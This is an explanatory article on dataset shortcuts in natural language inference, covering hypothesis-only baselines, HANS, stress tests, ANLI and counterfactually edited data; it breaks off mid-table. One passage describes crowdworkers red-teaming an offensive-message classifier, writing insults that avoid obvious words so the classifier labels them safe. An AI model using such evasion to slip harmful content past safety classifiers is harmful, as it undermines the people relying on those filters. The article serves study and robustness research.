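# Human-written adversarial counterexamples against spurious correlations in natural language understanding

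## Natural language inference and the shortcuts in its datasets

Human-written adversarial counterexamples are examples that people write so that an accidental pattern in a dataset points to the wrong answer. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing found that language models scored well on tests of understanding partly because of how crowdworkers had phrased the examples, and they then turned to these counterexamples. Much of that work concerns the task of natural language inference (NLI).

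In NLI, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick.

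The label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". It follows from a premise about two boys swimming there, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neutral with respect to one about two girls playing basketball. Someone who sees only the hypothesis should therefore predict the label no better than chance.

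### How crowdworkers wrote the data

The sentences about the dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 people worked on it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one possibly true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, a hundred times more than any comparable resource, split almost equally among the three labels. Wrong labels were not the main problem with SNLI. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the writer's intention. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases,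 and all five in 58%.

The Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI) followed two years later. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the procedure but took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their 387 annotators produced 433,000 pairs. The training set covers only five of the genres. Half of the test data is "matched", meaning it comes from those five genres, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five.

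Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same sources and writing procedure as the training data, and out-of-distribution if either differs. The mismatched half of MultiNLI is out-of-distribution only in its sources. The same pool of annotators wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions, so any habits they had appear in both halves. The best baseline model of Williams and colleagues scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. The similar scores could be a sign of robustness, but they could equally reflect habits common to both halves.

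### The writers' habits

Writing hypotheses in bulk is easier with a recipe. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several recipes from the finished corpora. To produce an entailed hypothesis, the writer makes the premise vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal", "beach" to "outdoors", or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For a neutral one, the writer adds something plausible that the premise does not mention, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective. For a contradiction, the writer uses negation. For example, one caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The neutral hypothesis says she is selling them "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says she is "not taking money".

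Negation is one of several easy ways to write a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, noticed that SNLI's writers often said the person in the photograph was asleep, which rules out nearly any activity that a caption could describe. The word "cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues point out that workers had no guidance or incentive to write anything less obvious.

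The SNLI instructions may have strengthened these shortcuts. Their sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that this primed the workers. These samples cannot be the whole cause, because MultiNLI used different sample sentences for each genre and its labels still correlate with particular words. Vague words such as "some" and "something" go with entailment, "because" with neutral and "nothing" with contradiction.

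Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning regularities that predict the label and come from how annotators wrote the examples. Artefacts are one source of spurious correlations, or shortcuts, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in the task at large. Negation is a borderline case, because denying something is the natural way to contradict it, so the link between negation and the contradiction label is not just an accident of SNLI. Potts still counts it as an artefact in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. One could build a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels, and human readers would have no difficulty with it.

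### The hypothesis-only test

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. Gururangan and colleagues trained one with fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched half and 52.3% of the mismatched half. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%. Poliak and colleagues, with a neural network, reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% on SNLI with Naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence of single words. According to Potts, a student on the Stanford course, Leonid Keselman, had noticed the effect as early as 2016. Such different and crude methods all scored well above the baseline, so the signal is in the data. Newer models can still use it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations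 in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on SNLI and got 89.4% with the premise and 61.6% without it.

Classifiers showed smaller relative gains on datasets whose hypotheses people had not made up for the task. SICK, an older NLI corpus, also consists largely of descriptions of photographs, but its builders derived the sentences from existing ones using hand-crafted rules. Tsuchiya's classifier scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as always answering "neutral". Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written for the task.

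The pattern has exceptions, which limit what the test can prove. On one dataset with machine-made hypotheses, the classifier scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. Many of those hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient or aware of it, and when the participant is "experts" or "the campaign", general knowledge is enough to judge this without the premise. The cause of a high score therefore needs to be examined. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of weaknesses in such datasets, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) also warn that a dataset can contain cues even when models given only part of the input score near chance. The check has still become routine. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

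To find the guilty words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label), so it measures how much likelier the label becomes when the word is present. A word that doesn't change the label's probability scores zero. The same formula works for phrases. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all in contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. "In the" occurs far more often, but only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions, so its PMI is about 0.23.

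Raw PMI overrates rare words. A word that appears five times, always in contradictions, would also score 1.1. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. The rare word's counts become 105, 100 and 100, its share of contradictions falls to 34%, and its PMI drops almost to zero, whereas "nobody is" would keep a share of about 90%. After this correction, SNLI's top words for entailment include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", and those for contradiction include "nobody", "sleeping", "no" and "cat". None of the top five contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. The 67% accuracy therefore depends on many weak cues, which makes the problem hard to fix by hand. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

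A classifier can succeed using these cues alone, but this does not show that a model trained on both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, but the Hard part may well contain more examples that are difficult or doubtful for other reasons.

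Tsuchiya's experiment is more direct. He trained a neural network on complete SNLI pairs, where it reached 76.8% accuracy, and then at test time replaced every word of every premise with a symbol for "unknown word". The network still labelled 54.1% of the pairs correctly. It scored 66.0% on the examples that his hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 33.7%, about chance, on the rest. Although it was trained on complete pairs, the network had learned to classify hypotheses on their own.

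### Word overlap and HANS

PMI is applied here to one word in one sentence, so it misses any cue that lies in the relation between the two sentences. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of automatic shortcut detection, identifies this as the method's main limit. SNLI has such a cue. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can learn to treat a hypothesis made of the premise's words as entailed.

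McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models trained on MultiNLI had learned this rule. The MultiNLI training set has 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that violate it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit these without giving up the rule, by learning a second shortcut about negation.

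The three researchers built HANS, a challenge set, which is a test that targets one known weakness. In a typical item, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The content words all match, but the hypothesis does not follow. Other items target two narrower versions of the overlap rule. One is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, which fails because "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". The other is that a premise entails any complete clause inside it, which fails because "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 items. In half of them the premise does entail the hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap gets that half right and the other half wrong.

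This is almost exactly what happened. BERT, a pretrained model from Google and then the state of the art, scored 84% on MultiNLI. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS items where overlap gives the right answer. On the items where overlap misleads, BERT scored 16% for the general rule, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for clauses, where chance is 50%. It got every item wrong when the subject and object changed places. Three older models did about as badly or worse. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, with crowdworkers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers made mistakes about equally often on both kinds of item, so overlap doesn't explain their errors. UNMASK tested BERT again in 2026 and found that it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed items for the general rule.

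McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, because other work had shown that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects. To support this, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI and retrained BERT, which then solved HANS almost perfectly. The improvement carried over unevenly to another dataset, built on comparisons. Where word overlap is misleading, accuracy there rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. When the added examples included passives that are not entailments but none that are, BERT got every passive entailment wrong, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut of treating passives as non-entailments.

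### The NLI stress tests

HANS covers one family of shortcuts. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) had sorted a leading model's errors on MultiNLI by apparent cause and written programs to generate test items for six of the causes. Later experiments on counterexamples often report results on these tests. The table gives the range of accuracy for six models from 2017 on the matched version of each test; the numerical test has only one version. The same models scored 63.5% to 74.2% on the ordinary matched MultiNLI data.

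| Stress test | How the program makes an item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Pairs a sentence with a copy in which one word has become its opposite ("love", "hate"); the label is contradiction | 6.3–36.4% |
| Numbers | Changes a quantity in a sentence from an algebra problem, or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2–31.3% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% |
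| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% |
| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7% |
| Spelling | Swaps two letters in a word of the hypothesis ("teh") or substitutes a neighbouring key | 51.1–68.3% |

The overlap, negation and length tests add statements that are always true, so the correct label doesn't change. Naik and colleagues expected the negation test to make models answer "contradiction" too often, but the models answered "neutral" too often instead. The added words had made the two sentences less alike, which affected the answers more than the word "not" did. On the antonym test, about 86% of the errors were false entailments between sentences that differ by a single word. Most errors on the numerical test were also false entailments. Much of the difficulty of every test except spelling therefore comes from word overlap,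 and a better score on the negation test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything about negation. The antonym labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 100, at least two of three annotators confirmed the contradiction in only 86% of cases.

Training on such items did not fix the weakness. Naik and colleagues trained a network on a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from about 51% to 69%, close to its ordinary level. When the test used "green is not red" instead, accuracy fell to 49%.

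### What a test score leaves open

An ordinary test set cannot expose a model's reliance on these shortcuts, because its examples come from the same writers as the training set and the shortcuts work equally well on both. A model that compares the premise with the hypothesis and one that mostly recognises turns of phrase can therefore score similarly. The concern is not limited to the models of 2018. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports shortcut patterns in eight large language models.

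Gururangan and colleagues explained why deleting the easy examples works poorly. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion also discards real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The problem is the proportions of the dataset rather than any single example, since "Nobody is in the pool" may be a perfectly good contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing each cue across the labels, and perhaps running a model during collection to flag hypotheses that rely on overused tricks. Balancing requires new examples in which a cue appears without the label it usually accompanies. Templates can produce any number of these, but only for weaknesses that a researcher has already thought of, and their wording is so uniform that it becomes a cue itself. To get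 more varied examples, researchers went back to human writers and changed the instructions.

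## How people write examples that break a shortcut

In 2019, two research groups tried new instructions for crowdworkers. One group asked workers to write hypotheses that a working NLI model would label wrongly. This is adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to make a model answer wrongly while other people still answer correctly. The other group gave workers an existing example, the seed example, and asked them to change as little of it as possible until a different label applied. A dataset that pairs these edited copies with their originals is called counterfactually augmented data.

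### Builders and breakers

A competition held two years earlier had already combined attacking a model with making small edits. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted it from "Build It Break It Fix It", a computer security contest about writing secure programs and finding vulnerabilities in them. "Builder" teams submitted programs that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. "Breaker" teams saw the programs' answers on one set of sentences and then received 500 others to alter. They submitted pairs of original and altered sentences, and the organisers encouraged them to explain every change. A pair broke a program if the program got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, a breaker might pair "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", expecting a simple program to take "mad"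 as a sign of dislike.

Each breaker team's score was an average over the programs, with more weight given to breaking more accurate ones. Two teams that chose their edits on linguistic grounds scored 31.2 and 28.7, while two that generated most of their edits by machine scored 19.3 and 7.5. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but people seem to have been better at finding weaknesses than the text generators of 2017.

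One edit in the competition defeated all six programs, but a reader could reasonably dispute its label. The original sentence called a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that was "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" and labelled the result positive. Ettinger and colleagues found other questionable labels, and some edits that changed much more than they had intended to allow. They recommended that outsiders check the labels in future.

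Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, replaced the expert breakers with crowdworkers and added the repair step. They trained a BERT-based classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to detect offensive messages, then asked workers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. Workers had two tries to earn each point, up to a maximum of five points a round. Once the researchers had 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them, and workers then had to get past both the original and the newest version. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

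The messages changed as well. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. Obscenities from a standard list appeared in 18.2% of these, but in 2.6% of the adversarial messages from round 1 and 1.2% of those from round 3. The word "not" became more common, and some workers used figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

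Retraining helped mainly against attacks. On the messages from round 3, the classifier trained on adversarial data reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best) of 59.9, against 13.7 for one trained on equally many ordinary messages. On the ordinary messages it scored slightly lower, 83.7 against 88.0. It also had weaknesses that the first three rounds had not exposed. When workers could place their message in a conversation, their average score rose again to 2.89, because a sentence that is innocent on its own can be an insult as a reply. One worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count".

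### Writing against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) brought this loop to natural language inference. They name both projects as inspirations, along with Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which workers earned a bonus if their examples produced a better model than a rival's. They intended their dataset, ANLI, to be a test that new models would not master within a year or two, and its training examples to repair the weaknesses that the writers found.

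A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk went through these steps:

1. The worker receives a passage of several sentences, which ANLI calls the context and which serves as the premise, together with a target label. The interface describes the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that deserves the target label but that the model might label differently.
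3. The model labels the pair at once, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker writes another hypothesis for the same context and label. This goes on until the model errs or the worker runs out of tries: five in the first round, ten in the later ones.
5. If the model chose another label, the worker explains why the target label is right and why the example was hard for the model.
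6. Two other people label the pair without the model's help. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third person decides.

The probabilities in step 3 give writers feedback they wouldn't have if they couldn't see the model's output. A writer who sees the model's confidence drop from 95% to 60% knows that the last change of wording helped.

One context from the first round is about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist and editorial director of a newspaper in Nuevo Laredo. It lists other outlets he worked for "prior to his assassination". The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote, "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model predicted neutral. In the explanation, the worker argued that an assassinated man must have had an assassin, and that the model had probably not recognised the phrase "laid waste". Both verifiers chose entailment.

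The explanation is a guess about the model, and nobody tested it. The hypothesis also shares almost no words with the context apart from the man's name, and Naik and colleagues had seen models shift towards predicting "neutral" whenever two sentences became less alike. The model may therefore have failed because of the idiom, the low word overlap, or both. The explanations are still useful to anyone studying the data. Facebook Research's *Adversarial NLI*, the documentation released with the dataset, states that every development and test example has an explanation, but only some of the training examples do.

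In one example, the context defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer, aiming for contradiction, wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model answered "entailment". The first verifier chose contradiction and the second chose neutral. The third broke the tie by choosing contradiction, so the example counted as a genuine model error.

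Verifiers can only report how they read a sentence. In a story from the third round, Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, because in conversation "some" suggests "not all". The model answered "entailment", as a logician would. Another example depends on its date. "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" was true in 2019, because it plays on two films of that name, from 1978 and 2004.

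### Where the examples go

The outcome of these steps determined where each example went in the dataset. If the model erred and the verifiers confirmed the writer's label, the example could go into the training set, the development set (which researchers use for tuning) or the test set. If two verifiers agreed with each other against the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example went into the training set. If nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. Hypotheses that the model labelled correctly also went into the training set, and no one checked them.

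This last group is by far the largest. Potts notes in his lecture slides that the model labeled most of the training examples correctly. By a rough estimate from the published error rates, about 16,000 of the roughly 169,000 examples in the whole dataset were confirmed model errors, and 6,400 of those make up the development and test sets. That leaves fewer than 10,000 in a training set of 162,865, or about 6%. Most of ANLI's training data therefore consists of failed attempts to fool a model. These examples may still be harder than ordinary ones, since their writers were trying to fool it, but only the development and test sets consist entirely of examples that did.

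The training set is also unbalanced across labels, unlike the development and test sets. It has 68,789 neutral examples, 52,111 entailments and 41,965 contradictions. One likely reason is that it includes unsuccessful tries, so a label that takes more tries ends up with more examples.

Three further measures were meant to keep the writers honest and the data varied. The first was a bonus, paid on top of the standard rate for each hypothesis that the model got wrong and other people confirmed. The standard rate also rose as the rounds became harder. Meta AI (2020), in its announcement of the dataset, describes the larger reward as an incentive to come up with hard examples. Because the bonus depended on verification, workers gained nothing extra by submitting a false label that the model "failed" to predict. Dinan and colleagues had instead used points with no cash value.

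From the second round on, the workers also faced an ensemble, meaning several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. The program picked a copy at random for each turn, so finding a quirk of one copy helped a writer little. Writers seem to have found weaknesses common to all the copies. Although an example only had to fool the copy in use, a model with the same design and training data as the round 2 ensemble scored 19.3% on that round's test set, and the equivalent model for round 3 scored 20.4% on round 3's. Random guessing would score 33%.

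Finally, Nie and colleagues reserved some annotators for the test set and kept their writing out of the training data, because a model can learn a writer's habits if that person's sentences appear in both. The best RoBERTa model scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the part written by these "exclusive" annotators. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, though a small drop is what one would expect if familiarity with the writers helped a little.

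### Three rounds

The model in the loop is static if researchers keep it fixed during collection and dynamic if they retrain it after each round. ANLI used a dynamic model over three rounds. The contexts in the first two rounds were Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. For the third round, Nie and colleagues added news, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to articles from WikiHow, and longer passages from an older NLI dataset. FEVER, in the table below, is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence.

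| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT-Large | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same plus round 2 |
| Text sources | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five other kinds |
| Contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
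| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model disagreed and verifiers confirmed the writer's label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Seconds per verified example, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

The two rows of error rates show that, in the first round, verifiers confirmed the writer's label in about 62% of the cases where the model had disagreed with it. In the second and third rounds, they confirmed only about half. In the remaining cases they overruled the writer or could not agree, so the model may well have been right. Without verification, a large share of the "errors" in the test sets would have been the writers' errors, and this problem grew as the models improved.

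Verifiers agreed about as much on the examples in ANLI's development and test sets as annotators did on SNLI. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in ANLI's three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The comparison favors ANLI, however, because its figures exclude pairs on which the verifiers disagreed too much.

Fooling the model became harder over the rounds. The error rate rose slightly in the third round, from 8.1% to 8.6%, because of the new text sources. On Wikipedia contexts alone, the third-round rate was 6.9%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average. The models were improving, as Nie and colleagues conclude from the falling error rate, but retraining on adversarial examples was only one of several changes between rounds 1 and 2. RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, replaced BERT, and the training data grew to include all of FEVER.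 Writers also got ten tries per context instead of five, so a context on which they never fooled the model could add ten failures to the count.

Changing the model made a large difference by itself. BERT scores zero on the first test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, labelled 47.6% of the set correctly without having seen any adversarial examples. Much of what the writers found in round 1 was therefore a weakness of BERT rather than of training on SNLI and MultiNLI, and it's hard to say how much of the later drop in error rates came from the new examples.

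The changes in writers' strategies call for similar caution. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguistics expert classify all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning they require, which took several hundred hours. They expected a weakness to fade from the data once the model had trained on it, because writers could no longer use it to fool the model. Reasoning about numbers, such as working out a person's age from two dates, seems to fit this pattern, falling from 40.8% of examples in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Over the same rounds, the share that depended on basic matters such as negation, comparison and "and" or "or" rose from 31.4% to 50.2%.

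The timing fits less well. The round 2 model was the first trained on round 1's numerical examples, yet the share of such examples written against it hardly changed. The share halved in round 3, when the contexts changed. According to Nie and colleagues, 72% and 73% of the contexts in the first two development sets contain numbers, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, compared with only 42% in the third. Writers may therefore have used fewer numbers because the contexts contained fewer. Both explanations could be partly true, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

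The expert disagreed with the labels of 2% to 3% of the examples in each round, which is low for material this convoluted. The largest category in every round, at 58% to 64%, was reasoning from general knowledge or a sense of what is plausible. For example, one hypothesis about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost reads "The Lamppost was stationary." The writer explained that lampposts don't typically move.

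### Editing an example until its label changes

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) starts from the distinction between features that cause a label and features that merely occur with it. Photographs of seagulls often show a beach, but the beach doesn't make the bird a seagull. Similarly, a negative film review may contain the word "horror", but the film's genre isn't what makes the review negative. If someone rewrites the review to make it positive and changes nothing else, "horror" occurs once with each label and no longer helps to predict it. The person rewriting it doesn't need to know that "horror" was a cue, as long as they see no reason to change it.

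The researchers applied this to two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and NLI. For the reviews, they used IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000. They excluded the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and sent each one to two workers. The workers saw the review and its new label. The researchers asked them to make "a small number of changes" so that the text stayed coherent and the new label described it accurately, and told them not to make unnecessary ones.

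Workers found several ways to turn a review around:

- They replaced a judgement. One of the "worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the "wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8.
- They turned a fact into a hope, so that a world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic".
- They hinted at sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words of praise.
- They weakened a claim. A film that became "more and more intriguing" was now "only slightly more intriguing".
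- They inserted a remark, such as "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" after a mention of the lack of action.

The researchers spent four weeks reading every revised review. They rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. For 60 of the originals, neither revision was acceptable. For each of the others, they kept one revision, chosen at random if both were acceptable. This left 2,440 pairs of reviews: 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

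Two people had edited each review, so the researchers could check whether editors told to change only what is necessary change the same words. They marked the positions that each editor had changed and divided the number that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The average was 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks and 16.2% for the longest ones. So a review usually has many places where an edit can help reverse its verdict, and each editor picks some of them. An edited pair therefore shows one change that is enough to reverse the label, but doesn't show all the words on which the label depends.

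### Editing pairs of sentences

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of the three labels. Workers edited only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in the other. Each task required two new versions, one for each label the original did not have, so a complete family has one original and four edited copies. The instructions explained the labels as "definitely True", "definitely False" and "May be True", and otherwise matched those for the reviews.

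One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. They often had to be more inventive when editing a premise. The hypothesis "He is fishing" was neutral when the premise described a man standing on a riverbank. A worker gave the man "only a camera", which made the hypothesis a contradiction. For the hypothesis "A tall person on a bike", another worker changed the cycling competition in the premise to one for people above seven feet.

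Edits to the premise directly counter the hypothesis-only shortcut. The original pair and its two edited copies share the same hypothesis but have three different labels. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis must give all three the same label, so it can get only one right. Edits to the hypothesis offer no such guarantee, because the worker is again writing hypotheses to fit an assigned label, much as SNLI's first writers did.

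The words that workers inserted show both effects. When workers edited premises to turn a contradiction into an entailment, "sleeping", one of SNLI's strongest signs of contradiction, was among the ten words they inserted most. Presumably they made the hypothesis true by describing the person in the premise as sleeping, which pairs the word with a new label. But when they edited hypotheses to produce a contradiction, "no" was among the ten most frequent insertions, which repeats the old habit of using negation to write contradictions.

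Three workers from a different group then checked each edited pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and reviewed the remaining pairs themselves. They kept a family only if all four edited copies passed, which removed about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 originals with 6,664 edited copies for training, and another 2,400 edited copies for validation and testing. The combined training set of 8,330 pairs is about a twentieth the size of ANLI's.

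The researchers accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 have work in the final datasets. Workers earned $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each verification. In pilot studies, they needed about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence, so revising paid roughly $8 to $10 an hour. The study cost $10,778.14, or a little under a dollar for each of the roughly 11,500 edited texts that the researchers kept, including the checks and the rejected work.

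### What each method asks of the writer

Neither method tells workers about negation, word overlap or any other known cue, so the artefacts they target depend on what else guides them. ANLI writers look for whatever makes the model fail, using its answers as a guide. The editors in Kaushik and colleagues' study never see a model, and their instructions don't mention one. They are guided only by the new label and the rule against needless changes, and an edit counts as a success whether or not any model would have got it wrong, although Nie and colleagues describe these edits as made "to break the model".

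This difference determines which shortcuts a method can break. Suppose a model takes "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. An ANLI writer who is given a passage about someone asleep and the target label "entailment" can exploit this by writing "Someone is sleeping." If the model gets it wrong, the example is a counterexample to the cue. But the writer may never try this, and if the model doesn't rely on the cue, the method yields no counterexample, even if the cue is common in SNLI. The writer can also fool the model without exploiting an artefact. The model that missed "laid waste to" may not have learned the idiom, and an example that exposes a gap in knowledge doesn't necessarily break a shortcut.

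Editing doesn't depend on how any model behaves. The text an editor leaves unchanged, including any cues researchers haven't noticed, appears with both the old label and the new one. But if most editors use the same few words to create a contradiction, those words stay correlated with that label in the edited copies, and the correlation may become stronger. The original examples also limit what editors can write. An edited SNLI pair is still two short sentences about a photograph, whereas an ANLI writer starts from a passage of several sentences and can make any claim about it.

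The two jobs also require different skills. To fool a model repeatedly, a writer has to guess how it goes wrong and revise that guess after each failed attempt. An editor has to recognize which words determine the label and change only those. Both methods need other people to check the result, which makes them more expensive than just asking for sentences. Nie and colleagues thought ordinary collection was probably cheaper than their method for this reason, though they added that ordinary examples should be checked too. They left a proper comparison of cost and time to later work.

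Later projects developed each method for testing as well as training. Dynabench, a web platform, extended the loop of writing, fooling and verifying to other language tasks. Researchers who built contrast sets had experts make the small edits and used the results only as test data. The ANLI loop can continue as long as someone pays for another round, whereas an edited dataset is finished once every seed example has its copies. Whether those copies are enough depends on what a model can still learn from the words the editors changed.

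## Theory: what a model can still learn from such examples

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, argues that a model that relies solely on a spurious correlation cannot label both an original example and its edited copy correctly. This argument works for features that the editors left alone, but it doesn't cover the words they changed or a model that combines a shortcut with something else. It therefore doesn't show that a model cannot overfit counterexamples.

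### Counting labels

If 70 of 100 hypotheses that contain "not" are contradictions, a model can get 70% of them right by answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears. If workers then edit the premises so that each hypothesis appears once under every label, the 100 hypotheses occur in 300 pairs, 100 for each label, and "not" no longer predicts the label.

The same is true of every other word in those hypotheses, any combination of their words, and their length. The claim therefore holds in the sense that a model could memorise all 100 hypotheses and still get only one pair in three right without the premise.

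It fails when workers edit the hypotheses instead. Suppose they turn 60 other pairs into contradictions by inserting "not". The word now occurs in 160 hypotheses, 130 of them in contradictions, so its link with that label is stronger than before.

| Hypotheses containing "not" | Contradictions | Other labels | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| With premise edits | 100 | 200 | 33% |
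| With 60 insertions of "not" | 130 | 30 | 81% |
| With both | 160 | 200 | 44% |

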